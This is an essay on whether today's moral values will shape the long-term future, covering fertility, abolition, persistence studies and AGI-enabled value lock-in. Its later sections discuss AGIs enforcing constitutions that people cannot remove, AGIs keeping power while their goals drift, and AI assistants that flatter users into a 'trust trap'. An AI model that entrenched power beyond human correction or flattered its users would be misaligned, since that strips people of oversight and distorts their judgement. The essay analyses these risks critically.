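This assumes that every child keeps the group's values. Suppose instead that some children in each generation leave, adopt the majority's values and have 1.6 children per woman like everyone else.

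| Children who leave the group | Group's share after 5 generations | First generation in which it exceeds half | Share in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 5th | 100% |
| 10% | 38% | 7th | 79% |
| 20% | 24% | 11th | 57% |
| 40% | 7% | never | 14% |
| 50% | 3% | never | 0% |

The group can't stay above half of the population if more than about 23% of its children leave, and its share shrinks towards zero if more than about 47% do. Above that second level, its larger families mostly add new members to the majority.

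Real groups differ widely in the share of their children they retain. Roughly 85% or more of Amish children join their parents' church as adults. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of Americans raised as Mormons still called themselves Mormon. The group in the example would eventually make up 68% of the population if it lost children at the Amish rate of about 15%, but only 23% at the Mormon rate of 36%. Membership is an imperfect measure of values, though, because people can leave a church and keep most of its morality, or stay and reject much of it.

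A group can also keep its members while its values change. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government put intense pressure on the church. As Forethought recounts, the church's president announced in 1890 that God had told him to end the practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. The generation that grew up after the Second World War also moved away from its parents' values in many rich countries at once. If modern life keeps changing the values of children from traditional families, those families' higher fertility may never make up for the loss.

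The group's fertility might fall too. Assadi mentions the Amish as the standard example of a small group that could take over, but recommends *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a research note that disputes the idea that population growth must eventually speed up. Even if every child copied the group's values, the population would grow in the long run only if those values kept producing more than about two children per woman. The fertility argument is strongest for a group that is isolated, keeps nearly all its children and has large families for many generations. A wider society that depends on the group's taxes or soldiers may not leave it isolated for that long.

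### Do patient and generous people win?

Christiano hoped that competition would favour people who care about the distant future, partly because patient investors end up with more money. Forethought suggests that altruists might also have more children, as another way to help people later.

This can be slow. Suppose patient altruists own 1% of all wealth, and their savings grow at 3% a year while everyone else's grow at 2%. They will own less than 3% after a century and half after about 470 years. If people make the most important decisions about the future in the next hundred years, and those decisions last, the altruists will be too late to have much influence on them.

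Patience also helps Crawford's fanatics, or a man who saves to build a thousand monuments to himself. Forethought adds that patient people may be wrong about morality. It may even be right to give less weight to benefits in the distant future.

Generosity can be a competitive disadvantage. An altruist who gives half her income to people who are hungry today has less to invest than an equally patient miser. Selection therefore favours altruists who keep postponing their gifts. Like Christiano's space settlers, they could wait to help others until they are safe from rivals. But Bostrom warns that people who suppress what they care about to compete may have to do so forever, or may stop caring about it. Waiting works only if parents can pass on generosity for many generations in which children rarely see anyone act on it.

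## How far have past moral changes depended on chance, and how long did they last?

Parents pass many of their values on to their children, but wars, migrations and new religions can undo centuries of teaching. According to the wash-out objection, history is so turbulent that any change we make to people's values today will fade long before it can affect the distant future. A teacher in Carthage in 300 BC might have made the city kinder for several generations. But the Romans destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, and probably no one is kinder today because of that teacher.

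Suppose that a reform makes people more generous than they would have been, and that 90% of the difference survives from each generation to the next. Measured in generations of the full difference, the total effect is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The reform does as much good as one that lasts at full strength for ten generations, or about 300 years, and then disappears. Its total benefit is almost the same whether humanity survives for another thousand years or another billion. If the ten-point shift in the 80/20 example faded like this, its gain over 1,000 centuries would fall from 6 points to 6 × 3/1,000, or about 0.02 points. Moral regress would fade in the same way, so anyone who accepts the objection also has less reason to fear regress.

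To answer the objection from history, we need a change in values that lasted and that would not have happened anyway.

### Could slavery have survived?

MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery. Most large farming societies practised slavery for thousands of years. Individuals sometimes condemned it, but no mass movement opposed it until the late eighteenth century. MacAskill thinks the movement might never have arisen, though *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as saying only that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

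He relies heavily on *Moral Capital* (2006), in which the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why the British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier. Many British people already disliked slavery, but few had tried to end it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for a campaign. During the conflict, the British and the Americans accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery. After Britain lost, opposing the slave trade was a way to show that its empire still deserved respect. If Britain had won, the slaveholders of Virginia and South Carolina could have helped Caribbean planters block reform. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Brown for its podcast, he isn't convinced by any of the arguments that abolition was bound to happen.

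Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this effort cost nearly 2% of national income a year, including lost trade and higher sugar prices, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. They attribute the effort largely to politics in Parliament, where governments needed the votes of religious reformers. In 1833 Parliament also agreed to pay slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to free the people they held.

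These costs are hard to explain if Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. But they don't show that abolition was unlikely. Britain was growing richer, and more of its people could read and vote, so it might have been willing to pay these costs even if the American Revolution had gone differently.

The economic explanation for abolition goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams argued that slavery became less profitable as Britain industrialised, so abolition ended an institution already in decline. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade, and few historians have defended Williams's explanation since. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that almost all scholarship on abolition now at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not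 inevitable.

However, economic change could have made abolition likely even while slavery was profitable. Industrialisation created a large class of manufacturers and workers who didn't own slaves. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more of them a say in Parliament and removed seats that Caribbean planters had controlled. A year later, Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Similar changes were under way in other countries, so if the British campaign had failed, another might have succeeded.

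Nearly every country abolished slavery within about two centuries, which suggests a common cause, but these cases are not independent. Brazil, for example, banned the import of slaves in 1850 after the British navy began seizing slave ships in its harbours. Several northern American states started to end slavery before the British campaign began, but their reformers had lived through the same revolution, and many belonged to the same Quaker networks. Slavery also disappeared from medieval England without a mass movement, but English colonists later took it up again. So economic change may be able to end slavery in one place without making people unwilling to bring it back.

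In Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that MacAskill attributes abolition to moral change and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slaveholders. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and Haiti escaped only by defeating his army. In the United States, slavery ended after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. These other causes make abolition less dependent on a few British campaigners, but they don't make it inevitable, since most slave revolts failed and the American war could have ended differently.

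The evidence from Britain covers a few decades, and over longer periods there would have been other chances to abolish slavery. Suppose the campaign of the 1780s had failed and each later century had a 20% chance of producing a successful one. The probability of slavery surviving another five centuries would have been 0.8^5, or 33%, but the probability of it surviving another twenty would have been 0.8^20, or about 1%. On average, abolition would have come 500 years late. Plant's estimate of a 300-year delay corresponds to a chance of about a third per century.

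Abolition was contingent over a million years only if there was some chance that slavery would have become steadily harder to end. For example, slaveholding governments might have learned to prevent every revolt and silence every critic. Historians can study how close the British campaign came to failing, but they have no evidence about what would have happened in the year 3000 if it had failed.

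### Hatred that lasted for centuries

Economists have tried to measure how long values last by comparing places. During the Black Death, people in many German towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while people elsewhere left them alone. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), asked whether the towns that had pogroms in 1348–50 were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Of the 325 towns they found with a Jewish community in both periods and clear records from the plague years, 235 had had a pogrom. One of their measures of later antisemitism was the number of letters readers sent to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic Nazi newspaper.

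| | Towns without a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Towns with a synagogue or prayer room where attackers damaged it in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

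The two groups of towns were similar in wealth, religion and the size of their Jewish population. Comparing towns with their nearest neighbours, typically about 20 miles away, gave similar results.

Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in large numbers until the seventeenth century, so in many places the hostility must have survived without any Jews present. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that sculptures, religious plays and festivals helped preserve it. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 massacre of Jews every year until 1968.

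Antisemitism did not last everywhere. In the trading cities of the Hanseatic League in northern Germany, the link between medieval and modern antisemitism was close to zero. The link was also weaker in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Values may last longest where few people arrive or leave, and most people today live in places much less isolated than a small German town in 1500.

Some of the differences rest on very few cases. Only 20 of the towns had a pogrom in the 1920s, and 19 of these had also had one during the plague. Two more attacks in the 1920s among the towns without a medieval pogrom would have cut the ratio between the two groups' pogrom rates from about seven to between two and three. Over 90% of the towns with a medieval pogrom had none in the 1920s, so a medieval pogrom was a poor predictor of a later one.

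A difference between towns can also last while values change everywhere. In 1928 the Nazi vote was 1.3 percentage points higher in towns where a pogrom had taken place in the Middle Ages. Over the next four years, the party's national share rose by almost 35 points. For judging how good or bad the future will be, this rise matters far more than the small gap between towns.

### Ploughs, gender roles and the climate

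Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working the soil with a hoe. Men did most of the field work where people farmed with ploughs, while women did most of it where people moved from plot to plot with hand tools. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether this division of labour still affects what people think about women. They found that the descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes about gender today, and that fewer women among them have jobs, run businesses or enter politics.

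To check whether societies that already favoured men were quicker to adopt the plough, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughs help much more with some crops, such as wheat, than with others, such as millet. Soil and climate determine which of these crops grow well in a place, whatever its people think about women. The link remained when the researchers used only the differences in plough use that soil and climate explain. It also appeared among the children of immigrants in the United States, who live under the same laws and in the same economy. Women whose ancestors used ploughs were less likely to work outside the home. In a post for Oxford University Press, the researchers warn against concluding that only history matters.

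In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Giuliano and Nunn asked why some traditions last longer than others. They reasoned that customs are most useful when children face the same conditions as their parents, so they measured how much the climate varied from one generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900. People whose ancestors lived with a more variable climate consider tradition less important today.

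If this is right, the long survival of some medieval values is weak evidence that ours will survive. Technology now changes people's lives more in one generation than the climate did in most centuries, so children have less reason to copy their parents.

### Are the links real?

Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways. The south of Italy differs from the north in income, climate, diet and history, so almost any two of these will seem to be connected. A study that treats every town as independent evidence will therefore overstate the certainty of its results.

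The economist Morgan Kelly tested how serious this problem is. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), he replaced the historical cause in each of 27 studies with a random pattern in which nearby places had similar values. These random patterns often predicted modern outcomes better than the real history did. A year later, in *Understanding Persistence*, he added simple checks for regional trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

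*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) gives an example of how such errors arise. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each town two unrelated scores, each of which was similar among nearby towns. A standard test should find a significant link between unrelated scores about 5% of the time, but it found one 38% of the time. Because neighbours were so alike, the variance of an average was about 20 times what it would have been with independent towns, so the 250 towns gave only as precise an average as about 12 independent ones.

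In *Persistence* (2020), Voth, one of the economists behind the pogrom study, defended this kind of research. He complained that Kelly had chosen the weakest of several measures of antisemitism, the Nazi vote in 1928. For attacks on synagogues, another of the measures, a random pattern did better than the medieval pogroms only 2% of the time. Kelly had also tested the first and simplest calculation in each study, without the controls added later. In Becker and Woessmann's study, which found that Protestant parts of nineteenth-century Prussia were more literate, a random pattern beat the simplest version of the result 56% of the time but the version with full controls only 1% of the time.

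Conley and Kelly answered part of this complaint. They re-examined 30 studies with all the original controls and used a stricter method to allow for similarities between neighbours. For each study they calculated a p-value, which is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were really none. Only 2 of the 30 p-values were below 0.05, the usual threshold. The p-value rose to 0.12 for the Prussian study, from below 0.001 to 0.18 for the plough study, and from 0.01 to 0.07 for both the study of climate and tradition and the study of medieval pogroms. For the pogroms, they again used only the Nazi vote, so they did not answer Voth's point about the other measures.

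Two successes out of 30 is about what we would expect if none of the links were real, since 5% of 30 is 1.5. But the test is so strict that it will miss many real effects. For most of the studies it effectively compares only four large regions, and to count as significant a link must be more than one and a half times as strong, relative to its uncertainty, as is usually required. There is also a hint that some of the effects are real, because if none were, about half of the 30 p-values should be above 0.5, and only five are. However, journals' preference for striking results could produce the same pattern. Conley and Kelly conclude that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" whether the influence of the distant past is overwhelming or trivial.

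Voth agrees that selective publication is a problem. He observes that we might expect areas that had many witch trials to treat women worse today, but that nobody has published a study showing this. He suspects that researchers may have looked for the link and failed to find it. If economists mostly hear about values that lasted, they will overestimate how long values usually last.

Even a real link may not mean that people held the same values all along. Voth describes research on Austrian towns that Ottoman armies attacked in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. For most of the twentieth century, these towns were no more right-wing than others. Their support for the far-right Freedom Party rose sharply only after 2005, when the party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union. Street names and coats of arms had preserved the memory of the attacks, and politicians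 later made use of it.

The pogrom study is fairly good evidence that some local differences in hostility can last for centuries. The evidence that ploughs still shape gender roles is weaker. Neither is strong enough to show that values usually last this long.

### Do societies become harder to change?

MacAskill accepts that most changes fade, but thinks that changes made at some moments can last. He compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets. He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" and thinks that society is still malleable. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser calls it contentious that history follows this pattern, that society is now malleable, and that we can shape its future values.

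MacAskill's examples include the US Constitution and ancient China. The framers wrote the Constitution in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years but only once in the last fifty. In China, according to A Happier World, a video series based on the book, a long period of war also produced the "hundred schools of thought", including Confucianism. Confucianism later became the empire's official philosophy, and officials studied it for most of the next two thousand years.

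Both examples also show rigid societies becoming malleable again. The US Constitution gained no amendments between 1804 and 1865, then three in five years, because the Civil War had removed the slaveholders who would have blocked them. China abolished its Confucian civil service examinations in 1905, and within seventy years a communist government was running campaigns against Confucius.

We also call a period "early" only after we know that a stable one followed. People living through it may not be able to tell whether one will follow. Many periods of upheaval left no lasting order, and historians looking for early plasticity are less likely to pick those. To test MacAskill's pattern fairly, we would have to list periods of upheaval without knowing what came next, then count how many led to a lasting order.

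In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser thinks that MacAskill, who wants to preserve many different values, underestimates how deeply people disagree and how strongly they will resist values they find repugnant. If so, people who try to shape the world's values may provoke a backlash that undoes their work. A longtermist could reply that Confucian officials and Christian missionaries spread their values widely despite resistance. Still, the resistance Schliesser describes makes it less likely that the whole world will settle on one set of values without force.

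Readers who commented on that post were blunter. One found it easy to believe that bad political systems could last a long time, but objected to stretching "as far as I can predict" to forever. Another, Alex SL, said that some beliefs might be impossible to dislodge without a massive crisis, but ridiculed the idea that they would last millions of years. Crises are frequent on that timescale, so even a value that only a crisis can dislodge will not last.

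### From centuries to millions of years

Voth reports that income per person in 1500 still explains 20% of the differences in income between countries in 1998. If this link keeps weakening at the same rate, income in 1500 will explain about 4% by 2500 and less than 0.1% by 4000. Values could fade faster or more slowly than wealth, but a link that is surprisingly strong after five centuries can still disappear within a few thousand years.

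Some values may last until an event ends them rather than fade gradually. Suppose the chance of such an event is the same in every century.

| Chance of ending in any century | Chance of lasting 600 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 94% | practically 0% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.001% | almost 100% | 90% |

If a value has lasted for 600 years, we can be fairly sure that its chance of ending was below 50% per century. But we can't tell whether it was 1% or 0.001%, because the value would probably have lasted either way. Over a million years, a value with a constant 1% chance of ending per century would almost certainly end, while one with a 0.001% chance would probably survive. Even a complete record of human history would not settle the question, since our species is only about 300,000 years old. The chance of ending could also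 change over time, as it did for small German towns when the railways arrived.

The wash-out objection is therefore probably right about most changes in values, but this may not make them unimportant in expectation. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a new value will have a 10% chance of ending in each century, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the figure is only 0.001%. In the first case the value lasts 10 centuries on average, and in the second it lasts 100,000. Its expected duration is

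0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100,000 = about 1,010 centuries,

and 99% of this comes from the case she considers very unlikely. If she lowers the probability of that case from 1% to one in a million, the expected duration falls to about 10 centuries. Studies of pogroms and ploughs can't tell her which probability is more reasonable. That depends mainly on whether new technologies could protect values from the wars, migrations and changes of mind that have ended them in the past.

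## Could one set of values become fixed for a very long time?

Many rulers have tried to fix what their subjects believe. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. When she died in 1558, after five years on the throne, her half-sister Elizabeth I succeeded her and outlawed the Mass. Other rulers kept control for longer, but they too died and left power to successors who disagreed with them, or rebels or foreign armies overthrew their governments. Values could last much longer if new technologies removed these obstacles.

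### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the fullest discussion of this possibility. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. On their definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes remain seriously possible. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before some moment, but afterwards hold only a few of them and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

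A feature can lock in before it exists. For example, if events in 2060 made it nearly certain that everyone would be a Confucian by the year 5000, Confucianism would have locked in that year, even if hardly anyone followed it at the time.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill praises this definition but finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a trap nobody can leave. In the cases that worry him most, powerful people could change society but never want to. There is also no sharp line between notable uncertainty and slightly less uncertainty. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times afterwards, but which country became dominant could still affect how good the future is.

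MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, we can expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good we should expect the future to be. The last condition excludes permanent but trivial differences, such as which side of the road people drive on.

### Removing the causes of moral change

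The wash-out objection assumes that values will keep changing as they have in the past. MacAskill replies that values could change unpredictably for a time and then settle, as a roulette ball does when it lands in a slot. Values have changed for particular reasons, and advanced technology might remove those reasons.

Institutions change when the people who run them stop sharing their founders' aims. After Reconstruction, for example, officials stopped enforcing the amendments that protected Black Americans. A government with AGI could prevent this by training an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself, or the government could build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. The government would keep copies of the original AGI in several places, and could restart one to check that the goals of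 the AGIs enforcing the constitution had not changed as they learned new things. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's robots, which would make it easier for states to make binding promises.

If people lived very long lives, younger generations would no longer replace older ones. In Inglehart's view, that replacement did much to spread tolerance after 1945. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

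People who die could still make their values last if they could design their successors. Religious groups such as the Mormons lose some of their children to the wider society, but parents who could choose their children's preferences would not have to lose any. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose makers will decide what the AIs want. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported him, so he would not need secret police. A free society might also fix its values this way without intending to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it could end once parents can ensure that their children share their moral views.

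People also change their minds, but precise control over their own beliefs and preferences could stop this. A religious zealot might make his faith immune to any evidence. Members of a political party might make their loyalty permanent to prove its depth, and then expect others to do the same. Some of these choices would remove any motive to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey her religious teacher and to want to keep that desire.

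New inventions have often upset established ways of life, but they would stop doing so at technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything they can. Long before then, advanced AI could help rulers predict floods, epidemics and the results of their own policies, so they would be less likely to lose power through bad luck or mistakes.

Conquest has ended many regimes, including Nazi Germany, but a government that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Rival powers could also last indefinitely if attacking was much harder than defending. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found better weapons, but at technological maturity there would be no better weapons to find. MacAskill thinks settled star systems might be this easy to defend. Their first owners could then keep them for as long as they wanted, so it would matter enormously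 how the stars were first divided. Letting people keep whatever they reached first would favour the groups that were most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. The stars could be divided up soon after AGI, because the sun probably produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

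Most of these changes would not be enough to lock in values on their own. An immortal ruler can still lose a war, for example, and a world government can still change its policies. The case for lock-in is strongest if several of these changes happen close together, as MacAskill expects after AGI.

### How ten years of power could become permanent

If the leaders of a world government were nearly sure of staying in power for ten years, they might use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. A short period of control could then become permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

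Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, 17 of them add up to more than a million years. The table compares three cases in which the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years.

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 300 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 4% | practically 0% |
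| 10% in every period, with each period twice as long as the last | about 60% | 17% |
| Halves with every period (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) | about 82% | 81% |

In the middle case, the leaders still lose power eventually. They have a good chance of ruling forever only in the last case, which requires their risk of losing power to be lower in each period than in the one before, even though each period is twice as long.

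The process could begin before we have the technologies needed to complete it. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution might have begun it. If the United States is the first country to build AI far more capable than people, and then bases AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, some of the framers' values might last as long as civilisation does.

Leaders can take the early steps toward lasting control without planning to rule forever. A government might introduce mass surveillance because AI has made it easier to create biological weapons, and later find that surveillance also protects it from its opponents. Once in control, people of almost any outlook, from liberals to fascists, have a reason to stay there, because giving up power risks a takeover by people with opposing values.

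### How much could be settled this century?

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Variance measures uncertainty as the average squared distance between the possible outcomes and their mean. In the 80/20 example, suppose generous and narrow values are equally likely to prevail. The mean is 50, both outcomes are 30 points from it, and the variance is 30², or 900. The variance would fall by a third, to 600, if by 2100 the chance that generous values will prevail had become either 79% or 21%. The expected value of the future would then be about 67 or 33.

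So a great deal could remain open even if MacAskill is right. His figure of a third is a judgement, not a calculation, based partly on his expectation that AIs will speed up research so much that a country with a small lead soon becomes far more powerful than all the others.

The answer also depends on when AGI arrives. In 2025 Forethought cited Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AI experts' answers to a similar question in April and May 2026. Their median probability was 80% that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Under the survey's high standard, an AI must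 outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

These dates may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most experts had underestimated it, as had superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

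Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an earlier milestone, the point when a leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They estimate that AI has been advancing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. At 75% of the scenario's speed, a company would reach the milestone in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

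### Could AI assistants slow moral change by accident?

Values might also become harder to change even if no one tries to make them permanent. In the Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values and acts on them, which pulls the user back towards the values she held in the past.

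The model treats values as positions in a space. Let *V* be the user's values, *M* the assistant's record of them, and *E* the values that would serve her best under current conditions. Conditions change, so *E* moves at a speed *v*. In the simplest version, with a single user,

d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. In the long run all three positions move at the same speed, with the user's values behind by

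*E* − *V* = *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

With the researchers' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the user's values are 40 time steps out of date. The delay would be 20 steps if the assistant had no pull, and 120 if α rose to 0.5. An assistant that learns faster does less harm. Raising λ to 0.5 with α still at 0.1 cuts the delay to 24 steps.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this version any increase in α makes the user and her assistant fit current conditions less well. This is unsurprising, because the assistant's only information in the model is its user's past values.

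The researchers also simulated populations facing a sudden change in conditions. Users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) were still far behind 120 steps later. Users with a strong pull kept relying heavily on their assistants, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, whether or not its advice suits the new conditions. The researchers call this a trust trap, and it is harder to escape when the assistant flatters its user.

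The delay can also slow change in society as a whole. Suppose that institutions follow public opinion at a rate κ, so the values that serve people best depend partly on the values they already hold. The long-run speed of change is then

*v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)).

If κ is 0.05 and the other settings keep their default values, society changes at a third of the speed *v*. It would change at half of *v* if assistants had no pull, and at a seventh of *v* if α were 0.5.

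These equations describe delay rather than lock-in, because change never stops. After a single shock, the user always catches up in the end. At the default settings, the remaining gap settles into halving about every 32 steps, or about every 89 if α is 0.5. The model has no births or deaths, so it can't show what would happen over generations.

They do cite some evidence that assistants can influence people. In one experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But that AI changed people's views rather than keeping them fixed.

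The researchers also assume in their model that people do better by keeping up with change. They acknowledge that a strong pull towards old values could be useful if society were abandoning human rights. For example, an assistant that held Germans to the values of 1928 might have done some good in 1933. The researchers suggest that assistants should weaken their pull and update their records faster when a user's values don't suit current conditions. Someone would have to decide which values suit current conditions, and that person would have great influence over everyone else's values.

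### Do long-lived powers keep their values?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality gives nobody stable values or control of the world. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, but bacteria constantly compete with one another. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software does not die either, but programmers keep altering it and it gradually stops working well. Hanson concludes that lock-in requires a power that keeps its values and takes over the world. The only plausible route to lock-in he finds in MacAskill's 2022 book is a single AI that quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen.

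MacAskill's later essay partly answers this by arguing that a country could fix its own values without taking over the world if it could defend itself indefinitely. Hanson's examples also come from a world in which people die, change their minds and invent things. MacAskill expects technology to remove these causes of change. The examples show that survival alone does not keep values fixed, but they are weaker evidence about a government that could design its own citizens.

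Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that values could be fixed forever. But a billion years of bad values would still be a disaster, and if star systems are easy to defend, the aliens might not change much.

Attempts to prevent lock-in might cause it. In his book, MacAskill recommends a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, and limits on competition between countries in the meantime. Hanson thinks any authority strong enough to enforce these limits would probably make values converge much faster than competition would.

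### Would copied goals stay the same?

Storing an AGI safely for a million years may be the easy part of keeping values fixed. Suppose a government keeps five copies in different places and replaces any lost copies using the surviving ones. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in any century and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same century is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. Over a million years, this adds up to about one in a million.

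Extra copies do not protect against a fault they all share. If the original AGI misunderstood the constitution, every copy will misunderstand it in the same way.

An AGI whose goals never change must also apply old rules to new cases. A constitution might protect every person without settling whether two people who merge their minds are still two persons. Copies of the AGI that have learned different things might answer differently, and the founders may never have had a view. The original AGI could rule on such disputes, but after a thousand years it might not understand them. It might also be unable to tell whether newer, much more capable AGIs still share its goals. To check this, people would need a reliable way to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings.

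If the copying failed, humanity still might not be free to choose its values again, because the AGIs could keep their power while their goals drifted. People would then live under a government they could not remove, with values nobody had chosen.

### Would generous values be the ones to last?

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in but doubt that concern for the distant future will be among them, because it would first have to become a leading ideal around the world. People favour themselves, those close to them and the near future. Even MacAskill admits that it took him a long time to accept longtermism, and less committed people may never accept it.

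This argument is weaker if a small group could impose its values on everyone else, because the ideal would then need far fewer supporters. But such a group would probably be partial too, since people who seek power for themselves are more likely to get it than people who care about strangers a million years from now.

MacAskill hopes to keep the future open by fixing only a few values, such as tolerance, that let people go on improving the rest. He calls this the lock-in paradox, because it means locking in some values to prevent a more complete lock-in. Persson and Savulescu object that a tolerant society may let intolerant movements grow strong enough to win a violent conflict and impose their own values. A society could try to prevent this by tolerating everything except attempts to end tolerance, but someone would have to decide what counts as such an attempt.

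Persson and Savulescu think people need moral enhancement, including by biological means, to make them less partial. The same techniques could make people more loyal to a party or a leader, and the people deciding how to use them would still have the partial motives the techniques were meant to correct.

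## Would people with different values come to agree, or strike bargains?

It matters less whose values become fixed if people with different values would eventually reach the same moral views after reflection, which is called moral convergence. But convergence can make today's values matter less only if it happens before anyone locks in the future. People who never agreed might also make a deal that gave each of them most of what they wanted.

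Convergence can be bad. If everyone with generous values would come to hold narrow ones after enough thought, today's values would make no lasting difference, but the future in the 80/20 example would be worth only 20.

### Why people might converge

Owen Cotton-Barratt defends convergence in his post *Moral ~realism* (2024). His "convergent morality thesis" holds that a sizeable share of all possible minds, including ours, would end up wanting roughly the same things if they knew more and had thought for longer. He is about 75% confident of this, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, though he says the figure could easily change. The thesis doesn't require moral realism, because minds might converge even if no moral truth caused them to.

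Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes mostly from how moral thinking seems to work. People who reflect often reach answers that would have persuaded their former selves. He is more likely to move towards the views of a clever person who has thought hard about a topic than the reverse. If he had to give someone control of the universe, he would care less about that person's current moral views than about whether they would try to work out the right thing to do. He feels less sure of this when he thinks about people from very different cultures.

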